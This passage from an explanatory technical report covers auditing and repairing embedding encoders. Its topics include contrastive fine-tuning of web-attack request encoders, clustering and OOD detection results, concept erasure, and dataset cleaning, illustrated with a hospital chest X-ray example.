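Two attacks at a distance of 0.8 have a loss of 0.32, which training can reduce by moving them closer together. An attack and a normal request at a distance of 0.2 have a loss of 0.045, which training can reduce to zero by moving them at least 0.5 apart.

On its own, this loss would push the encoder to map all requests of a class to a single point, erasing the differences between kinds of attack. To prevent this, Gniewkowski added an anchor, a second loss equal to half the squared distance between each request's new embedding and its original one. An optional third term penalises changes to the encoder's weights, but he found that training was stable enough without it or with the lower layers frozen.

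The procedure he calls lightweight used many labels. The number of labelled requests ranged from 10% to 50% of each encoder's original training data. Even 10% is about 750 requests for UNSW-NB15, 3,600 for CSIC2010, 9,900 for ISCXURL2016 and 27,800 for MALICIOUSURL.

His case for small budgets comes from an earlier study of text documents, *How to Select Samples for Active Learning?* (2023), in which an annotator only has to say whether two documents belong together. With answers for 100 pairs, AMI was 7% to 84% higher than with the best unsupervised method, depending on the collection. Another 400 pairs added much less. On a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, they raised AMI from 0.496 to 0.525. Asking about ambiguous pairs often helped, but random pairs did surprisingly well. However, the study took the answers from existing labels, so its simulated annotator never made a mistake,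 whereas radiologists comparing scans would sometimes disagree.

### Before and after

The table gives ARI and F1 for each labelling budget.

| Dataset and score | Before | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXURL2016, ARI | 0.158 | 0.926 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| ISCXURL2016, F1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MALICIOUSURL, ARI | 0.340 | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.628 |
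| MALICIOUSURL, F1 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.977 | 0.980 |
| UNSW-NB15, ARI | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.473 | 0.738 | 0.749 | 0.650 |
| UNSW-NB15, F1 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| CSIC2010, ARI | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.270 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| CSIC2010, F1 | 0.980 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.966 |

On ISCXURL2016, k-means went from barely recovering the classes to recovering them almost perfectly, while F1 hardly changed because it was already near its maximum. On MALICIOUSURL, ARI rose to 0.873 and then dropped to 0.628, although F1 kept improving. Gniewkowski suggests that too much fine-tuning made the clusters too tight or merged small groups. Chance may also have contributed, since the table has one result per budget and UNSW-NB15 dipped below its starting point at 20%.

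F1 on CSIC2010 fell by about 0.02. Gniewkowski suggests that the encoder may have unlearned shortcuts, but a second SHAP analysis only partly supports this. The score of the database command SELECT rose from 0.05 to 1.33, and that of "cache" rose from 0.14 to 0.37. However, the score of "cache" fell from 24% to 13% of the score of the percent sign, the top token in both analyses, so its relative influence shrank but did not disappear. Gniewkowski proposes masking shortcut tokens such as "cache" during fine-tuning and then repeating the audit.

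After the repair, AMI for k-means on two-dimensional plots of ISCXURL2016 rose from 0.20 to 0.99 with PCA, but only from 0.20 to 0.33 with t-SNE. Someone who looked only at the t-SNE plot would have missed most of the change.

OOD detection improved for every unfamiliar dataset when MALICIOUSURL was the familiar one:

| Unfamiliar data | Neighbours, AUROC | Neighbours, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis, FPR95 |
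|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXURL2016 (near) | 0.639 → 0.813 | 0.942 → 0.599 | 0.503 → 0.830 | 0.912 → 0.644 |
| CSIC2010 (middle) | 0.857 → 0.993 | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.205 → 0.977 | 1.000 → 0.000 |
| UNSW-NB15 (middle) | 0.949 → 0.988 | 0.193 → 0.013 | 0.371 → 0.968 | 0.959 → 0.121 |
| Random background (far) | 0.742 → 0.941 | 0.440 → 0.245 | 0.968 → 0.992 | 0.190 → 0.045 |

This is better evidence for the repair than the rise in ARI, because the fine-tuning loss used no unfamiliar data. However, both detectors still wrongly accept about 60% of the URLs from ISCXURL2016, the hardest case and the dataset most like the familiar one.

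### Transfer to other datasets

Gniewkowski also tested whether a classifier trained on one dataset could recognise attacks in another. He froze the random forest and used the first dataset's encoder to embed the second dataset. The four datasets gave 12 combinations of training and target dataset. Fine-tuning lowered F1 in five, raised it slightly in two and left it unchanged in five.

These changes matter less than the level of the scores. A rule that flags every request as an attack catches all the attacks, so its F1 depends only on how common attacks are. The table compares this rule's F1, calculated from the sizes of Gniewkowski's test sets, with the range of F1 scores for the three transferred classifiers.

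| Target dataset | Flag everything | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIC2010 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| ISCXURL2016 | 0.879 | 0.754–0.881 | 0.758–0.881 |
| MALICIOUSURL | 0.667 | 0.667–0.687 | 0.638–0.669 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.833 | 0.828–0.831 | 0.741–0.831 |

A classifier that raises an alarm for every URL in ISCXURL2016 would get an F1 of 0.881. After fine-tuning, no transferred classifier beat this rule by more than 0.003.

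When Gniewkowski retrained only the random forest, using labels from the target dataset, F1 returned to about its usual level. He concludes that the embeddings still contained the necessary information and that only the classifier's boundaries were misplaced. That may be right, but the test is lenient because five token counts are enough for a high F1 on most of these datasets. A retrained classifier could therefore do well on almost any reasonable embeddings.

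### When the repair optimises the audit score

If fine-tuning reduced the contrastive loss to zero, all requests of a class would have the same embedding, and the two classes would be at least 0.5 apart. K-means with two clusters would then recover the classes exactly, giving an ARI of 1. Contrastive fine-tuning therefore optimizes almost directly for a high ARI. The rise from 0.158 to 0.997 shows that the training worked as designed, but not that the encoder stopped using shortcuts.

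Suppose our hospital fine-tuned RAD-DINO on scans in which all pneumonia cases came from one scanner and all healthy cases from another. The encoder could satisfy the loss by grouping the scans by scanner. The clusters would then match the diagnosis perfectly on these scans, but not once a pneumonia patient was scanned on the other scanner. Gniewkowski warns of this problem and recommends same-class pairs that differ in nuisance factors, such as two pneumonia scans from different scanners.

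The original ARI was informative partly because nothing had optimised it. After the repair, a high ARI can no longer rule out a shortcut, so the auditor needs a different test. A hospital without labels also couldn't choose settings or encoders as Gniewkowski did. He used the class labels to choose the number of clusters, and he ran the second round of OOD tests on the encoders with the best clustering scores.

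In a separate experiment on photographs, Gniewkowski trained a classifier to improve an audit score, the share of its visual explanation that fell on the labelled object instead of the background. Fine-tuning on the 20 ImageNet classes with the lowest scores raised the score by about 0.07 on average and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. To check the result in another way, he attacked the classifier by altering square patches of the images, which the training had not prepared it for. Accuracy under attack rose by 9.8 percentage points for the smallest alterations and by 1.0 for the largest. These gains make the improvement more credible than the audit score alone would. He also cautions against maximising the score, because the background is sometimes legitimate evidence.

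### What a held-out check would need

A convincing check would keep the requests used for fine-tuning out of the final test. This is a particular concern for CSIC2010, because all of its attacks are in the test set, so the attacks Gniewkowski used for fine-tuning must have come from there. He does not say whether he removed them before measuring again. Removing exact copies would not be enough, because the dataset's creators generated many requests by filling in the same web pages with different values.

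The auditor would also need a third set of labelled requests for choosing the number of clusters, the labelling budget and when to stop, so that the final test set plays no part in these choices. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds would show whether a drop like the one on MALICIOUSURL is real.

At least one test should measure something the loss did not reward. The auditor could leave one type of attack, such as SQL injection, out of fine-tuning and then check whether the encoder groups those attacks together and away from normal traffic. The auditor could also check whether older uses of the embeddings still work. Jørgensen and Breitung (2025), in *Margins in Contrastive Learning*, study how to fine-tune sentence encoders for classification while preserving general similarity of meaning.

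The frozen classifier should then be tested on traffic from a new source, with the flag-everything rule as a baseline. *Building a large, realistic and labeled HTTP URI dataset* describes a suitable collection of 47 million requests that a public University of Seville website received over six months. Each request is labelled as normal or an attack. The records contain URLs but not full headers, so they best suit URL encoders.

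The auditor could also test whether the encoder had to change at all by using the same labels to learn a linear map of the frozen embeddings and running k-means on the result. If that worked equally well, the map would be the better repair, because it takes less compute and is easier to undo.

### Changing the stored embeddings

Gniewkowski advises trying lighter changes before retraining an encoder, such as adjusting the threshold or putting an OOD detector in front of the classifier. The lightest changes, such as scaling to unit length, affect only the stored embeddings. Our hospital should choose between the scaled and unscaled versions on one set of test scans and confirm the choice on another.

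If the scans cluster by scanner, the hospital can try to remove scanner information from the embeddings. A method called LEACE makes the smallest change to the embeddings, on average, that stops any linear classifier from predicting a chosen attribute. In the earlier two-axis example, where the second coordinate depended on the hospital, LEACE would remove that coordinate, and k-means would then split the scans by diagnosis. Fitting LEACE requires the scanner label for each scan used, but not the diagnosis.

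*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) tested LEACE on political documents that tended to cluster by source instead of by topic. Erasing source information from the embeddings improved the clusters for every combination of sources, although two multilingual encoders gained very little on one combination.

Linear erasure can leave an unwanted attribute easy to recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports an experiment in which a classifier recovered the attribute with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it. The classifier was presumably non-linear, since LEACE is designed to defeat linear ones. A stronger method, FaRM, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but also lowered accuracy on the main task from 75.8% to 73.9%.

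Erasure can also remove useful information. If one scanner serves mainly intensive care, erasing scanner information erases some of the difference between very ill patients and others. The hospital should compare a probe's accuracy for each scanner before and after erasure. It should also keep the original embeddings for OOD detection, because the edited ones may hide a fault in a scanner.

Sometimes the clusters are reasonable but not the ones the auditor wants. In *COBRA* (Van Craenendonck, Dumančić and Blockeel, 2018), k-means first produces more small clusters than needed, and a person then says whether pairs of them belong together. Many answers follow from earlier ones. If A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C, and if B does not belong with D, then neither A nor C belongs with D. *A3S* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses such answers to adjust an existing clustering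 by merging and splitting clusters. Neither method changes the encoder, so tools that depend on the embeddings keep working.

### Removing duplicates and errors

The fault may lie in the data. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) introduces SelfClean, which uses embeddings to rank three kinds of problem, including near duplicates and images that do not belong in the dataset, so that people can check the most likely cases first. It looks for near duplicates among the pairs of images with the smallest distances. To find images that do not belong, it runs single-linkage clustering and gives the highest rank to those that join the rest last.

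The third ranking, for wrong labels, needs the labels. If *a* is the distance to the nearest image with the same label and *b* is the distance to the nearest image with a different one, then

score = *b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

Suppose a scan labelled "healthy" lies 0.3 from the nearest other healthy scan and 0.1 from the nearest scan with pneumonia. Its score is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, which is low, so the label may be wrong.

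SelfClean normally trains a new encoder on the dataset it is going to clean, and skipping this step can greatly affect the results. In one test, Gröger and colleagues hid X-rays and images from faulty devices among photographs of everyday objects. An encoder trained on the photographs ranked the hidden images with an AUROC of 0.984. An encoder trained with labels on ImageNet scored only 0.114, which means it usually ranked the hidden images as more normal than the photographs. RAD-DINO has at least been trained on chest X-rays, but the hospital should still add a few images that it knows don't belong and check whether the ranking finds them.

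Near duplicates are hard to find among X-rays, which all look alike. On a collection of X-rays with artificially altered copies, SelfClean's AUROC was 0.985, but its average precision, which is high when the real duplicates are at the top of the list, was only 0.4%. There are so many possible pairs that even a good ranking puts many false candidates ahead of the real duplicates. Comparing patient numbers and dates first would shorten the list.

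Removing duplicates often lowers a model's test score, because the duplicates had inflated it. Suppose 150 of 1,000 test scans are near copies of training scans, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gets all of these and 80% of the others right. Its test accuracy is 83%, but its accuracy on new patients would be 80%. SelfClean estimated that 14.8% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, were near duplicates. Cleaning the test set lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's F1 by 4.1 percentage points and a linear classifier's by 0.6. Cleaning the training set as well changed either score by at most 0.2 points.

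Two years later, the same group checked this collection by hand in *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025). They gathered almost 500,000 judgements from 933 medical crowd workers and had experts review a sample. The table compares the results with SelfClean's earlier automatic estimates.

| Problem in Fitzpatrick17k | SelfClean, automatic | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Near duplicates | 14.8% | 21% |
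| Images that do not belong | Under 1% | 4% |
| Wrong labels | Under 1% | 32% |

The automatic mode used cautious settings, so low estimates are not surprising, but the gap for wrong labels is very large. Ranking did not help much with wrong labels either. SelfClean's AUROC was 0.583, and two other methods scored slightly below 0.5. On labels that researchers had changed at random, SelfClean had scored between 0.71 and 0.99. Real mistakes are harder to find because doctors and annotators tend to confuse diseases that look alike, and images of those diseases probably have similar embeddings too. Our hospital can reasonably use embeddings to find duplicates, but they are a poor substitute for a second reading of doubtful diagnoses.

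Gröger and colleagues warn against deleting every image flagged by a ranking. An isolated image may show a rare disease, and two nearly identical images may record the same patient's progress. For test sets, they recommend that a person confirm every removal and that nobody change the labels, because removing images or changing labels could bias the test in the model's favour.

### Collecting missing data

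An isolated scan may mean that the hospital has too few scans of that kind. *Assess an unlabeled data space*, a tutorial for DataEval, a Python library that checks datasets, shows how to look for such gaps without labels. The tutorial embeds 5,717 everyday photographs with a small network, clusters them and finds six outliers. A separate check for images with too few similar neighbours returns 57 "uncovered" images, including all six outliers.

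The tutorial sets the check to 0.01, and 1% of 5,717 is 57, so it would likely flag about 57 images in any collection of this size. An auditor can therefore probably learn little about the photographs from the count. The list of flagged images is more useful, but it could vary because the tutorial shortens the embeddings from 512 numbers to 128 with a layer of random, untrained weights. An auditor should repeat the check with several random seeds or use all 512 numbers.

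The tutorial also rescales all the embeddings to lie between 0 and 1. It uses the same minimum and maximum for every coordinate, so every image keeps the same neighbours, and any coordinate that dominated the others still does.

For images that are both outliers and uncovered, DataEval recommends collecting more images like them, and removing the originals only if that is not possible. This is sensible advice for our hospital if the isolated scans show children, because deleting them would leave the model just as untested on children. But if the scans are half-exposed images from a broken detector, collecting more would not help, and the hospital should repair the detector.

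*How much training data is enough?* considers when to stop collecting data for detectors of web attacks. It tracks several statistical properties of the traffic as it accumulates and suggests stopping when they level off. A hospital could similarly track how far each month's new children's scans lie from those it already has. If that distance levelled off, it would not prove that the collection is complete, because a kind of patient who never visits the hospital would not affect it.

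### Sending flagged scans to a person

A hospital can respond to an alarm without correcting its cause by having a radiologist read the flagged scans. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 575 of 10,000 scans, which would take about 19 hours to read at two minutes each, and only 80 of them were truly unfamiliar. Unfamiliar scans are not always the ones a model gets wrong, so the hospital should divide the reading time between scans with high unfamiliarity scores and scans on which the classifier has low confidence. Reading a few random scans from the rest would give a rough estimate of how many errors both checks miss.

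### Matching the repair to the finding

The table lists common findings with one likely cause each. The check matters because the same finding can have other causes, in which case the repair would do nothing or cause harm.

| Finding | Possible cause | Confirming check | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters follow the scanner | A nuisance factor dominates the distances | Scans with the same diagnosis still separate by scanner | Erase the scanner from the stored embeddings |
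| Clusters or alarms change greatly at unit length | Vector length dominates | Lengths vary widely and do not reflect the diagnosis | Change the normalisation |
| One small, very tight cluster | Duplicate scans | Image files and patient numbers match | Remove copies, or keep each patient's scans in one set |
| Isolated but valid scans | Too few scans of that kind | A radiologist recognises an ordinary but rare case | Collect more, and send such scans to a person meanwhile |
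| Isolated, damaged scans | Faulty equipment or processing | The original file shows the same fault | Repair the source and remove the scans |
| Good AUROC but poor FPR95 | A few familiar scans have extreme scores | The highest-scoring familiar scans share a feature | Add similar scans to the reference set, or move the threshold |
| Known unfamiliar scans look typical | Familiar scans form several groups around an empty centre | Nearest-neighbour distance finds them | Use nearest neighbours, or one mean per cluster |
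| Clusters are valid but not the ones needed | The data support several groupings | Clusters match another recorded attribute | Merge or split clusters using answers about pairs |
| Accuracy falls when a cue is absent | The classifier uses a shortcut | Covering or balancing the cue changes predictions | Retrain only the classifier on balanced data |
| Even a labelled probe cannot find a lesion | The embeddings do not contain it | A network trained on the images can find it | Try another layer or encoder, then fine-tune |

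The hospital should make one change at a time and write down beforehand which score it expects the change to improve. Gniewkowski recommends comparing each new version with a fixed set of earlier results on the same test data, and keeping the old version ready in case something gets worse.

Fine-tuning also creates work that the other repairs mostly avoid, because the new encoder's embeddings are not comparable with the old ones. The hospital has to run its whole reference set through the new encoder, retrain every probe and set every threshold again. Otherwise, the detector may flag ordinary scans because a different encoder produced their embeddings.
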